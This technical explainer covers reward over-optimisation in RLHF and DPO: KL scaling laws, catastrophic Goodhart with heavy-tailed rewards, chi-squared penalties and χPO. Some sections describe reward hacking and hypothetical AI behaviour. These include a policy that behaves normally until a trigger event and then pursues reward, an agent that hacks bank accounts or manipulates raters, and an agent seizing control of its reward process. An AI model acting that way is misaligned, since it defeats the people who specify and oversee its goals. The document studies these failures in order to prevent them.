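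With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a small β often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as KL kept rising. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost at once. IPO was the least affected, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline.

Rafailov and colleagues then fitted Gao's reinforcement learning formula to the results, using win rate in place of gold score. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the square root of KL, fitted about as well as Gao's formula, and it has essentially the same shape as the best-of-n formula. The data therefore support a curve in d that rises and then falls, but they don't show which formula describes it better.

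A developer could not have found the peak in win rate from the usual training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the training loss and the accuracy of the policy's β log u scores in ranking held-out pairs both had little or no relation to win rate. For IPO, the relation was weak and came entirely from larger models doing better on both the training statistics and win rate. Penalising length did not remove the decline, so the models were exploiting more than a preference for long summaries. The proposed explanation is poor coverage, since the loss hardly constrains responses outside the preference data.

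### Why reward grows with the square root of KL

The appearance of d in all these fits has a mathematical basis. Any policy's average reward minus β times its KL is at most β log Z, where β is once more the penalty weight. Suppose that the rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average of exp(r/β) is then exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so β log Z equals μ + σ²/(2β). For a policy with a KL of at most K, it follows that

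gain over the reference policy ≤ βK + σ²/(2β)

This is true for every positive β, and the limit is lowest at β = σ/√(2K), where it becomes

gain ≤ σ√(2K)

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that if reward is normally distributed under the reference policy with standard deviation σ, a KL divergence of D nats can raise mean reward by at most σ√(2D). The exponential tilt reaches this limit exactly, because it shifts the distribution by σ²/β without changing its spread, and its KL divergence is σ²/(2β²) nats. The maximum gain is 1.41 standard deviations at 1 nat and 4.47 at 10 nats, and doubling it requires four times the KL.

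Mroueh had already proved the limit for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. He stresses that no algorithm can exceed it, because it depends only on how the reward is distributed under the reference policy. The limit applies to both proxy and true reward.

A ceiling on the gain doesn't explain why the true reward falls, so Mroueh adds a second result. If the proxy overrates responses by an amount that grows with distance from the reference policy, the ceiling on the true reward drops by a multiple of a KL divergence. The new ceiling is a square-root term minus a linear term, which resembles Gao's best-of-n curve. The match is not exact, because the subtracted divergence is that of the policy that would be optimal for the true reward. But the result assumes the growing overestimation that one would like to explain.

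The square-root formula also relies on the Gaussian assumption, which does not hold in the three-response example. There, the proxy reward has a standard deviation of 0.31 under the reference policy, and Response C lies more than nine standard deviations above the mean. At 1.20 nats the formula would allow a gain of 0.48, but the optimal policy gains 0.85, mostly by exploiting C. Rare, extreme scores let a policy gain a lot of proxy reward with little KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that with heavy-tailed errors, the proxy reward can grow without limit while the true reward does not improve.

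### How much KL the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad and colleagues looked for such a law, and with it a rule for choosing the KL budget.

Their theory uses a simplified world. There is a large pool of possible responses, each with an independent Gaussian true reward. A prompt makes each response a candidate answer with probability p, so p measures how much the answers to different prompts overlap. The reference policy chooses among the candidates without knowing their rewards. The trained policy may also use M comparisons, which researchers collected without knowing which prompt would come up. Its gain is then at most

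σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first term is the KL limit derived above. The second comes from counting the responses in the comparison data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM, on average, are candidates for the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The best a policy could do is pick the highest of about 2pM Gaussian rewards, whose expected maximum is no more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the data term is 8.7 nats, and a KL budget above that doesn't increase the bound.

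Aouad and colleagues also construct a procedure that comes close to the limit. It ranks a set of about √(2M) responses by comparing every pair, then draws about e^K candidates from the set and keeps the highest-ranked one. When K and the amount of data are large, the gain is roughly σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}). The square root inside the logarithm halves the growth with M, so the gain falls short of the limit by a factor of at most about √2. This also holds for noisy labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, although it may require more data.

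To test the law, they repeated Gao's design with newer models. The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and paired them to get 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score reached with each proxy.

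For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score across ten dataset sizes. A line in √M explained 80.3% and a line in M 57.1%, so returns to more data clearly diminish very fast. The exact form is less certain, because a line in log M explained 99.0% and, with noisy labels, fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M) did. The two functions are hard to tell apart here, since √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over the range. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, though, statistical tests favoured √(log M).

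The researchers added data by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered just two prompts. The curve therefore shows only the effect of adding prompts, and more comparisons on the same prompts might help less. They tested best-of-n and the exponential tilt, which they approximated by reweighting the 8,192 sampled responses, but they didn't train a policy. Neither method can reach a response outside those samples, whereas reinforcement learning can move towards such responses over many steps. On the four prompts they examined, the gold scores were skewed towards low values rather than Gaussian, which suggests that the law tolerates some departure from its assumptions.

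The paper recommends letting the KL budget grow in line with log(pM). A smaller budget uses less optimisation than the data could support, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the rule is only useful for adjusting an existing budget. If a team has found that true reward peaks at 4 nats with 10,000 comparisons, then with 100,000 it could try adding log 10, or 2.3 nats. The constructed procedure's slower growth would justify adding only half as much.

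The theory implies that a budget far below log(pM) gives up potential gain, but not that a larger budget does harm. In the proofs, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons, so a policy's expected true reward always equals its expected proxy reward, and extra KL is useless but harmless. The harm comes from the errors of real reward models, which the theory leaves out. The fits concern the height of the peak, which the researchers located using the gold model, whereas the advice concerns the KL at which the peak occurs. A team using the rule should still check the true reward, with fresh human judgements, on either side of the suggested budget.

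## When a small KL divergence permits large harm

Two theoretical papers from 2024 argue that a tight KL budget may not be enough protection, even though the true reward usually falls only after the policy has moved some distance from the reference. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso) considers a reward model that very occasionally gives an enormous score. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues) considers a reference policy that has learned to predict what trusted people do. Both arguments depend on how reverse KL averages log u over the policy's responses. A response that the policy gives once in 1,000 times contributes only a thousandth of its log u, and even one that it always gives adds only the logarithm of its rarity under the reference policy.

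### An example with a heavy tail

The distribution of proxy rewards for responses drawn from the reference policy is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that a reward exceeds t falls more slowly than every decaying exponential as t increases. Formally, this chance multiplied by e^(at) must grow without limit for every a > 0. Otherwise the distribution is *light-tailed*. The normal distribution is light-tailed, and a standard normal reward exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ draws. If the chance of exceeding t is 1/t², the distribution is heavy-tailed, and a reward exceeds 10 once in 100 draws.

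Suppose the chance that a response scores above t is 1/t² for every t above 1. The average reward is then 2, and the responses that score above t have an average score of 2t. For a large t, we can raise the chance of exceeding it from 1/t² to 10/t by multiplying the probability of every response above t by the same factor and scaling down the rest slightly.

| t | Chance of exceeding t, reference policy | Chance of exceeding t, new policy | Gain in average proxy reward | KL (nats) |
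|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 19.8 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 20.0 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 20.0 | 0.00015 |

The gain is about 10/t × 2t = 20 at every t. The KL divergence is about (10/t)(log(10t) − 1), which shrinks towards zero as t grows. (The chi-squared divergence, by contrast, stays at about 50.)

A larger β does not help. With β = 1,000, the penalty at t = 10,000 is about 10.5, roughly half the gain, but at t = 1,000,000 it is only 0.15. The penalised objective has no maximum, because Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, is infinite for every β.

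### What the four theorems prove

Theorem 1 generalises the example. For any heavy-tailed reward distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. The proof raises the probability that the reward exceeds a threshold t from q to c/t. This raises the mean by about c or more, because the added probability falls on rewards above t. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/q). With a heavy tail, log(1/q) is eventually smaller than a·t for any a > 0, however small, so the KL divergence eventually falls below a·c as t grows with c fixed.

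Theorem 2 covers light-tailed rewards, for which a limit on KL divergence does limit the mean reward. A policy's mean reward is at most β · KL + β log Z, and with a light tail, Z is finite once β is large enough. As the KL divergence goes to zero, so does the largest possible gain in mean reward. For normally distributed rewards, this limit on the gain is the square-root law.

Theorem 3 extends the heavy-tail result to language models. Generating text only appends tokens, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so the construction can multiply each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. The KL divergence between the new and original policies then equals the KL divergence between their reward distributions. The new response probabilities determine the new policy's next-token probabilities.

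Together, these results produce what Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso call catastrophic Goodhart, in which the proxy reward rises greatly while the true reward barely changes. The name comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose that the proxy reward is heavy-tailed and the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. At t = 10,000 the proxy reward rises by 20, but a KL of 0.01 nats limits the change in the average true reward to about 0.15 in either direction. At t = 1,000,000 the limit is 0.02.

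"Catastrophic" here means that the policy ends up no better than the reference policy, not that it does harm. A tiny KL permits large harm only if the true reward has a heavy tail of losses. If each response with a proxy score above 100 had a true reward of minus that score, shifting probability as in the t = 10,000 row would lower the average true reward by about 20. An earlier forum post on the same results, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, gives the hypothetical example of an agent trained to maximise its expected wealth, whose best policy includes a tiny chance of hacking its bank account or causing hyperinflation. Such a policy would be hard to recognise from its output. The policy at t = 10,000 behaves like the reference policy 999 times in 1,000, so someone who read a few hundred responses would probably notice nothing.

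Theorem 4 is the reassuring one. Write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. If both parts are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls to zero. The exponential tilt explains why. Its factor exp(r/β) splits into one factor for the true reward and another for the error, and when the two are independent, the error's factor has no effect on the distribution of true reward. If the true reward is normal with variance σ², its average rises by σ²/β, as it would with a perfect reward model. (This argument needs Z to be finite at every β, so the tails must fall faster than any exponential, as normal tails do.)

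### Light tails are not enough if errors depend on quality

Theorems 1 to 3 do not assume independence, but Theorem 4 does, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* acknowledges that real reward models seem to violate it. Weaker assumptions that sound sufficient can fail. In one counterexample, the true reward is standard normal, and the reward model errs only on mediocre responses, those with a true reward between −1 and 1. Their errors are normal with a variance of 4 and average zero at every level of quality. If one keeps only the responses above some proxy score and then raises that threshold, nearly all the survivors are mediocre responses with lucky errors. Their average true reward levels off instead of growing without limit. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but selection favours the top of the mediocre range, so it is 1.)

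A similar effect can turn a gain into a loss, as Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose that the scores of right answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers are normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more, a moderate n in best-of-n helps and a very large n picks a wrong answer almost every time. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly

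n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, this is about 3,000. If the larger standard deviation is 1.5, it is about 7.

The penalised objective behaves the same way. Under the exponential tilt, the log odds of a right answer against a wrong one change by

(μ_c − μ_w)/β − (σ_w² − σ_c²)/(2β²)

With light-tailed distributions, a gap of 1, and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, the odds of a right answer are highest at β = 1.25, where they are about 1.5 times their value before training. Below β = 0.625 they are lower than before training, and at β = 0.25 they are about 1/400 of that value.

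This kind of dependence may also explain the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso think the most likely explanation is that responses with large errors tend to be bad, though they can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open models they tested.

### Reward tails in practice

A language model with a limited context has finitely many possible responses, so strictly speaking its rewards can't be heavy-tailed. In practice, it matters whether a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well up to very large values.

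*Catastrophic Goodhart* tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Each model scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores on Llama's responses looked approximately normal. An outlier made Starling's scores on random tokens ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor stand-in for a real reference policy.

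Sampling can't reveal events as rare as one in 100 million, so they also searched for high-scoring strings with a method designed to find text that breaks a model's safety training. The best string scored 2.24 with Starling, against an average of −0.33 for Llama's responses, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that copied Llama 99% of the time and produced this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.026. Keeping only the top-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's responses would have the same KL divergence and raise the reward far more. The search therefore found nothing like the enormous scores at small KL divergence in the theorems, although a better search might.

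Later measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined the scores that Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model, gave to a small Llama model's attempts at competition mathematics. The full distributions were skewed and often had several peaks, but the top 20% of scores fitted a normal curve in all nine additional cases. The gold scores that Aouad and colleagues examined also had their longer tail on the low side.

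However, estimates of tail shape are unreliable. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied scores from a toxicity classifier, with and without noise added to the language model's inputs. The estimated tail index, a standard measure of heaviness, differed between the two conditions by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but by only 0.009 with 30,000. The scores also looked heavy-tailed on their original scale from 0 to 1, but not after Zhou converted them to log odds. Zhou points out that the tests of Pythia and Starling included neither a fitted model of the tail nor a check that the estimates were stable. Those tests are therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

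Ordinary responses also don't show how a reward model behaves under attack. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) accept that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. They trained a Qwen policy to exploit a Skywork reward model, which received the policy's raw token IDs even though the two models map those IDs to different text. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. The experiment measured the tail under the trained policy, whereas the theorems concern the tail under the reference policy. It still shows that extreme scores can appear during training when a policy finds a weakness in the reward model.

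Zhang and colleagues also made rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10 while keeping their signs. The gold reward again rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but levelled off under Rényi divergences, which penalise large probability ratios more heavily. However, they used β = 1 throughout, and the same β does not make different penalties equally strong. Raising rewards to a power also stretches their scale (the eighth power turns a score of 3 into 6,561), which may account for part of the collapse.

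### Bounded rewards and the difficulty of finding these policies

Developers can rule out catastrophic Goodhart by bounding the reward. If every score lies between 0 and 1, a policy that changes its behaviour once in 1,000 times can raise its average reward by at most 0.001. Bounding only prevents unlimited gains at a small KL divergence. The rewards in the three-response example are bounded, and the optimal policy still exploits the reward model when β is small. Bounding can also do harm when the true reward is heavy-tailed. If a trading agent's reward clips profits and losses, any profit or loss beyond the limit counts the same as one at the limit.

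The theorems prove that bad policies exist at low KL, but they don't prove that training finds them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso think it is more likely that reward and KL would both grow without limit, in which case the true reward might grow too. They are more worried about a fixed KL budget. Once the proxy reward is large, a policy can raise it further by making its exploits more extreme. To stay within the budget, the policy can either exploit less often or let the quality of its other responses fall, and lower quality reduces the proxy reward far less than exploiting less often does.

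A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* objected that training would probably have to sample some of the extreme responses to learn such a policy, and that their scores would make them easy to spot as outliers. The example supports this. A million responses drawn from the reference policy have about a 1% chance of including a score above 10,000, but they will include about 100 scores above 100, which developers could investigate. According to the reply, the objection holds for current methods, but the concern is about future ones that optimise better or whose internal rewards people can't inspect.

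Heavy tails are also more plausible outside chat. The post mentions financial returns, agents that exploit bugs in a physics simulator to get values thousands of times higher than normal, and models that manipulate raters into writing down a huge number.

### A reference policy that predicts people

Cohen and colleagues' argument holds even when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The reference policy is usually a model trained to predict what people write, so it only approximates the people developers trust. Good prediction makes KL(trusted ‖ reference) small, and the RLHF penalty keeps KL(policy ‖ reference) small. KL(policy ‖ trusted) can still be large, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality.

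Suppose a trusted person never takes some harmful action, but the reference model gives it a probability of 1%. The person's KL divergence from the reference is 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the reference has a KL divergence of zero from it but an infinite divergence from the person. A policy that always takes the harmful action has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the reference.

A careful predictor should leave some probability on such actions, because its data can't show for certain what the person would do in a situation unlike anything in the data. Cohen and colleagues formalise this using Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction. It gives every computer program that could have produced the data a prior weight that halves with each extra bit of length.

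We can alter any program that describes how the trusted person behaves by adding an instruction to search for high-reward actions and take them once some event E has happened. Until E happens, the original and altered programs make identical predictions, so data from before E fit both equally well. Their relative weight therefore depends only on the length of the added code. If the added code is Δ bits long, the altered programs together keep a weight of at least 2^(−Δ). A policy that behaves normally until E and then pursues reward therefore has a KL divergence of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, from the predictor.

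This adds to the KL divergence only once, however long the policy keeps going. If the added code takes 200 bits, it adds at most 139 nats in total, whereas a limit of 10 nats per response allows 10,000 nats over 1,000 responses. The code can be short when both the event and the reward are easy to describe. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows extraordinarily slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

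To conclude that such a policy is *harmful*, we must also assume that getting nearly the maximum reward is itself dangerous. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent capable enough to take control of the process that sets its reward.

Limiting total variation instead of KL makes the problem worse, because the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even when the reference policy imitates the trusted person perfectly.

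### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test whether a real model behaves this way, Cohen and colleagues used the pretrained model Mixtral-8x7B as the reference policy. The trained policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. After each student reply, the policy received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply. Conversations lasted 256 tokens. The researchers capped the KL divergence for a whole conversation at 10 nats in four runs and 20 nats in three. They discarded one 10-nat run in which the policy had learned much less.

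The teachers learned to stay silent. A silent teacher tends to get an empty reply, which scores a neutral 0.5, and empty turns are so short that many fit into one conversation. The teachers used most of their KL budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing added little to the KL divergence. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns.

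GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts from the different teachers:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat policy | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat policy | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat policy against the 20-nat policy | 10-nat policy, 82.3% | 10-nat policy, 85.7% |

A KL divergence of ten nats is enough for a policy to always produce a pattern that the reference policy produces once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the policy is further from real teachers than from Mixtral, as the theory predicts. But their doubt rests on a guess about the training data, and they had no policy trained against real teachers' probabilities for comparison.

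They also tried longer conversations with the same total KL budget, which lowers the average KL per token. The share of silent turns stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. A low KL per token can therefore be misleading in long conversations, where one early shift can affect everything that follows.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple pattern in itself, whereas the new behaviour in the theorem is simple because "maximise the reward" is a short instruction. Cohen and colleagues say that they did not verify this part of the theory, and that both Mixtral and the training were too weak to show the full failure. The outcome was also bad but not dangerous, and a better reward would have avoided it.

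The theory assumes a predictor that uses Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run, and a neural network need not spread its probability in the same way. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful, open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a reason to worry about better predictors. The theorem also assumes one unbroken lifetime in which the predictor sees everything that has happened, which fits an agent working on one long task better than a chatbot answering separate prompts.

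### A more cautious reference policy

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty but changing the reference policy. Their reference policy, which comes from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the trusted person and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of those hypotheses assigns to it. For example, if one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the reference policy uses 0.7 and 0.1. These add up to 0.8, and the policy asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.2.

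If the correct hypothesis is in the set, the reference never gives an action more probability than the trusted person does. KL(policy ‖ reference) is therefore at least as large as KL(policy ‖ trusted), so a budget on the first also limits the second. The reference gives zero probability to any action the trusted person would never take, so no finite KL budget allows it. The correct hypothesis stays in the set with high probability if the threshold for keeping hypotheses is low enough, and requests for help become rare over time.

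Nobody has built such a reference for a language model, because the exact calculation is intractable. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this when a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the important possibilities. Their method also needs people available to answer, and it rules out actions that no demonstrator would have taken, including good ones.

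## Chi-squared penalties and caps on the probability ratio

Keeping the KL divergence small can fail to prevent extreme probability ratios because reverse KL penalises a response by only log u, where u is the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. This penalty grows slowly as u increases. The chi-squared penalty grows in proportion to u, and a cap on u forbids large ratios altogether. Either one limits how much a policy can exploit the reward model, and calculating that limit requires knowing the reward model's errors only on the reference policy's responses.

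### Why chi-squared tracks reward error

Let g be any number attached to each response, such as its length or its reward, and let ḡ be the average of g under the reference policy. Moving to a policy π changes this average by

E_π[g] − ḡ = E_{π_ref}[(u − 1)(g − ḡ)]

because u − 1 averages zero under the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the size of the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average of (u − 1)² is twice the chi-squared divergence D, and the average of (g − ḡ)² is the variance of g, so

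|E_π[g] − ḡ| ≤ √(2D · Var_ref(g))

Now let g be the reward model's error, the proxy reward minus the true reward. If the reward model fits the reference policy's responses well, the variance of g is small, and the inequality limits how far the average error can grow when the policy changes. An error that is the same for every response has no variance and does no harm. This suits preference data, since comparisons reveal only differences in reward and so cannot detect a constant error.

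In the three-response example, the error is 0 for A and B and 4 for C. Its average under the reference policy is 0.004 and its standard deviation is 0.126. Any policy with a chi-squared divergence of 0.5 therefore has an average error of at most 0.004 + 0.126 = 0.13.

The corresponding guarantee for reverse KL depends on the average of exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the error. A rare but large error can dominate that average while barely affecting the variance.

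### Heavy tails again

The catastrophic Goodhart construction raises the chance that the proxy reward exceeds a threshold t and leaves everything else almost unchanged. The table shows the penalty for raising the average proxy reward by about 20 this way, for three reward distributions.

| Chance of exceeding t under the reference policy | t | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ | 10,000 | 0.027 | 890,000 |
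| 1/t³ | 1,000,000 | 0.0004 | 89,000,000 |
| 1/t² | 10,000 | 0.01 | 50 |
| 1/t² | 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 50 |
| 1/t^1.5 | 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.22 |
| 1/t^1.5 | 1,000,000 | 0.00005 | 0.022 |

KL vanishes in all three cases. With the 1/t³ tail, the reward has a variance of 0.75, so by Cauchy-Schwarz any policy that raises the mean reward by 20 must have a chi-squared divergence of at least 267.

The 1/t² tail is the borderline case. This construction always needs a divergence of about 50, but the reward's variance is infinite, so the inequality sets no limit. A policy that amplifies responses in proportion to their scores can gain 20 with a divergence of 1, though it would have to include scores of up to about 10⁴⁴.

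With the 1/t^1.5 tail, the protection fails completely, and the chi-squared penalty shrinks towards zero, as the KL penalty does. Chi-squared therefore protects only if the variance is finite, while KL requires a light tail.

### The three-response example at equal proxy reward

If every response keeps some probability, the optimal ratio under a chi-squared penalty is

u(y) = 1 + (r(y) − r̄)/β

where r̄ is the average proxy reward under the reference policy, here 0.102. The ratio grows linearly with reward instead of exponentially. At β = 0.25, C becomes 12.6 times as likely as under the reference policy, compared with 963 times under reverse KL.

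The next table matches the two penalties on proxy reward instead of β.

| Penalty | A | B | C | Proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, β = 0.67 | 0.630 | 0.308 | 0.062 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 2.10 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.25 | 0.533 | 0.455 | 0.013 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

The reverse-KL policy gets much of its proxy reward from C, while the chi-squared policy gets nearly all of its from B. The chi-squared policy has the higher KL divergence, so a developer who plotted proxy reward against KL would rank it worse. But the Cauchy-Schwarz bound guarantees the chi-squared policy a true reward of at least 0.33, compared with at least 0.23 for the reverse-KL policy.

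Tuning β for each penalty widens the gap. The best true reward is 0.25 under reverse KL and 0.94 under chi-squared, which reaches it at β of about 0.10. Chi-squared also needs less precise tuning, since it beats reverse KL's best result at every β from about 0.006 to 0.56. It does not eliminate over-optimisation, because C becomes more likely than B once β falls below about 0.004.

All of this depends on C being rare under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gave C 10% of the time and A 80.1%. At a proxy reward of 0.80, C would have a probability of 22.4% under chi-squared and 22.9% under reverse KL, and both policies would have a lower true reward than the reference. No penalty based on u can be used to identify a bad response that the reference policy often gives.

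### Coverage

The argument so far treats the variance of the error as given. In practice it depends on how much preference data developers have, and the theory of offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed dataset, connects the two. Its central quantity is the *coverage coefficient* of a policy, the average of u over the policy's own responses:

C_π = E_π[u] = E_{π_ref}[u²] = 1 + 2D

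A coefficient of 1 means the policy is the reference policy. In the example, a policy that always answers B has a coefficient of 10.1 and one that always answers C has a coefficient of 1,000. The higher the coefficient, the more data from the reference policy it takes to judge the policy accurately.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of guarantee in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. With *all-policy* coverage, the amount of data needed depends on the worst-covered policy that training could produce. With *single-policy* coverage, it depends only on the policy one hopes to match. To compete with "always B" in the example, the data needed is proportional to 1,000 with all-policy coverage and to 10.1 with single-policy coverage.

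Their chi-squared objective uses the penalty β E_π[u], which equals β(1 + 2D). The constant doesn't affect the optimum, so their β in that objective corresponds to 2β in the scaling used here. Their mixed chi-squared penalty already includes the factor of ½, so its β needs no conversion.

The reason chi-squared achieves the single-policy guarantee fits in a few lines. Let ε be the standard deviation of the reward model's error under the reference policy. Let the trained policy have divergence D and the policy to match have divergence D*. The true reward of the trained policy can fall short for two reasons:

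- The reward model may overrate the trained policy, by at most ε√(2D), or underrate the other, by at most ε√(2D*).
- The penalty may make the other policy look worse than it is, by β(D* − D).

The shortfall is therefore at most

ε√(2D*) + βD* + [ε√(2D) − βD]

The bracket is at most ε²/(2β), however far the trained policy has moved, because βD eventually outgrows ε√(2D), so the bound doesn't depend on D. Setting β = ε/√(2D*) gives a total shortfall of at most 2ε√(2D*). Reverse KL doesn't reliably offset ε√(2D) in this way, because β · KL can be far smaller when the policy gives a few responses with very large u.

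For "always B" in the example, this choice gives β = 0.042, and the bound guarantees a true reward of at least 0.24. The actual true reward at that β is 0.89.

### A case where DPO goes wrong

Huang and colleagues construct an example to show that the problem lies in the algorithm as well as the data. For a single prompt, the reference policy gives a safe response with probability ½, and that response has a reward of ½. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One of them has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0, as do all remaining responses.

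For large n, there is about a 14% chance that the comparisons include neither rare response. The data then cannot show which of the two is good, and training may favour the wrong one. If it does, with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the policy DPO would produce gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time and has a true reward of 0.02. The policy with the mixed chi-squared penalty gives the safe response more than 99% of the time and has a true reward of 0.50, despite relying on the same mistaken rewards.

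DPO also lowers the probability of the safe response from 50% to 4%, even though it is the best response in the data. Developers have often seen DPO reduce the probability of preferred and rejected responses together, and Huang and colleagues offer this as one explanation.

A larger β largely fixes DPO's problem here, giving a true reward of 0.47 at β = 0.15. The full construction therefore includes a second prompt, on which the best response is only slightly better than the rest, so that a large β prevents the policy from learning to prefer it. With both prompts, DPO's shortfall is provably at least of order 1/log n for every β, with some fixed probability. The mixed penalty achieves order 1/√n. Halving a shortfall of 1/√n takes four times as many comparisons, while halving one of 1/log n requires squaring the number of comparisons. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO, a common remedy,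 doesn't help in this construction.

### χPO

The method that Huang and colleagues propose, χPO, is f-DPO with the mixed chi-squared penalty and an added clip. It replaces log u in the DPO loss with u + log u and minimises the average of

−log σ(clip[β(u + log u)(preferred) − β(u + log u)(rejected)])

With a chi-squared penalty, the optimal policy can make a response at most roughly 1 + R_max/β times as likely as it was under the reference policy, where R_max is the range of the true reward. Reverse KL allows factors of up to about exp(R_max/β). With R_max = 3 and β = 0.25, these limits are about 13 for chi-squared and 163,000 for reverse KL.

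The clip keeps the difference between the two scores within ±2R_max. Without it, a policy with an extreme u could imply a very large reward for some response, and the guarantee depends on the largest score difference, V_max. Since no true reward difference exceeds R_max, clipping does not change a correct one.

The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ and a suitable β, the shortfall against any chosen policy π* is at most a constant times

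V_max · exp(2R_max) · √(C_{π*} · log(|Π|/δ) / n)

where |Π| is the number of policies that the network could represent. The network must be able to represent the optimal policy, and the preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a single-policy guarantee for arbitrary preferences, including cyclic ones in which people prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

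This theorem is more useful for showing how the error scales than for predicting its size, because the factor exp(2R_max) is already about 403 when R_max is 3. The best β also depends on C_{π*}, which developers don't know in advance. If they set β in proportion to 1/√n using only n, the bound contains C_{π*} instead of its square root.

The penalty also works with a separate reward model. Huang and colleagues analyse a version that fits the reward model first and then penalises each response by βu/(1 + ηu) instead of βu. The small constant η stops the penalty from growing without limit. At the largest η the theorem allows, the penalty on one response can't exceed eight times R_max, which is still enough to deter exploitation. The guarantee for this version doesn't depend on V_max.

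### What χPO did in practice

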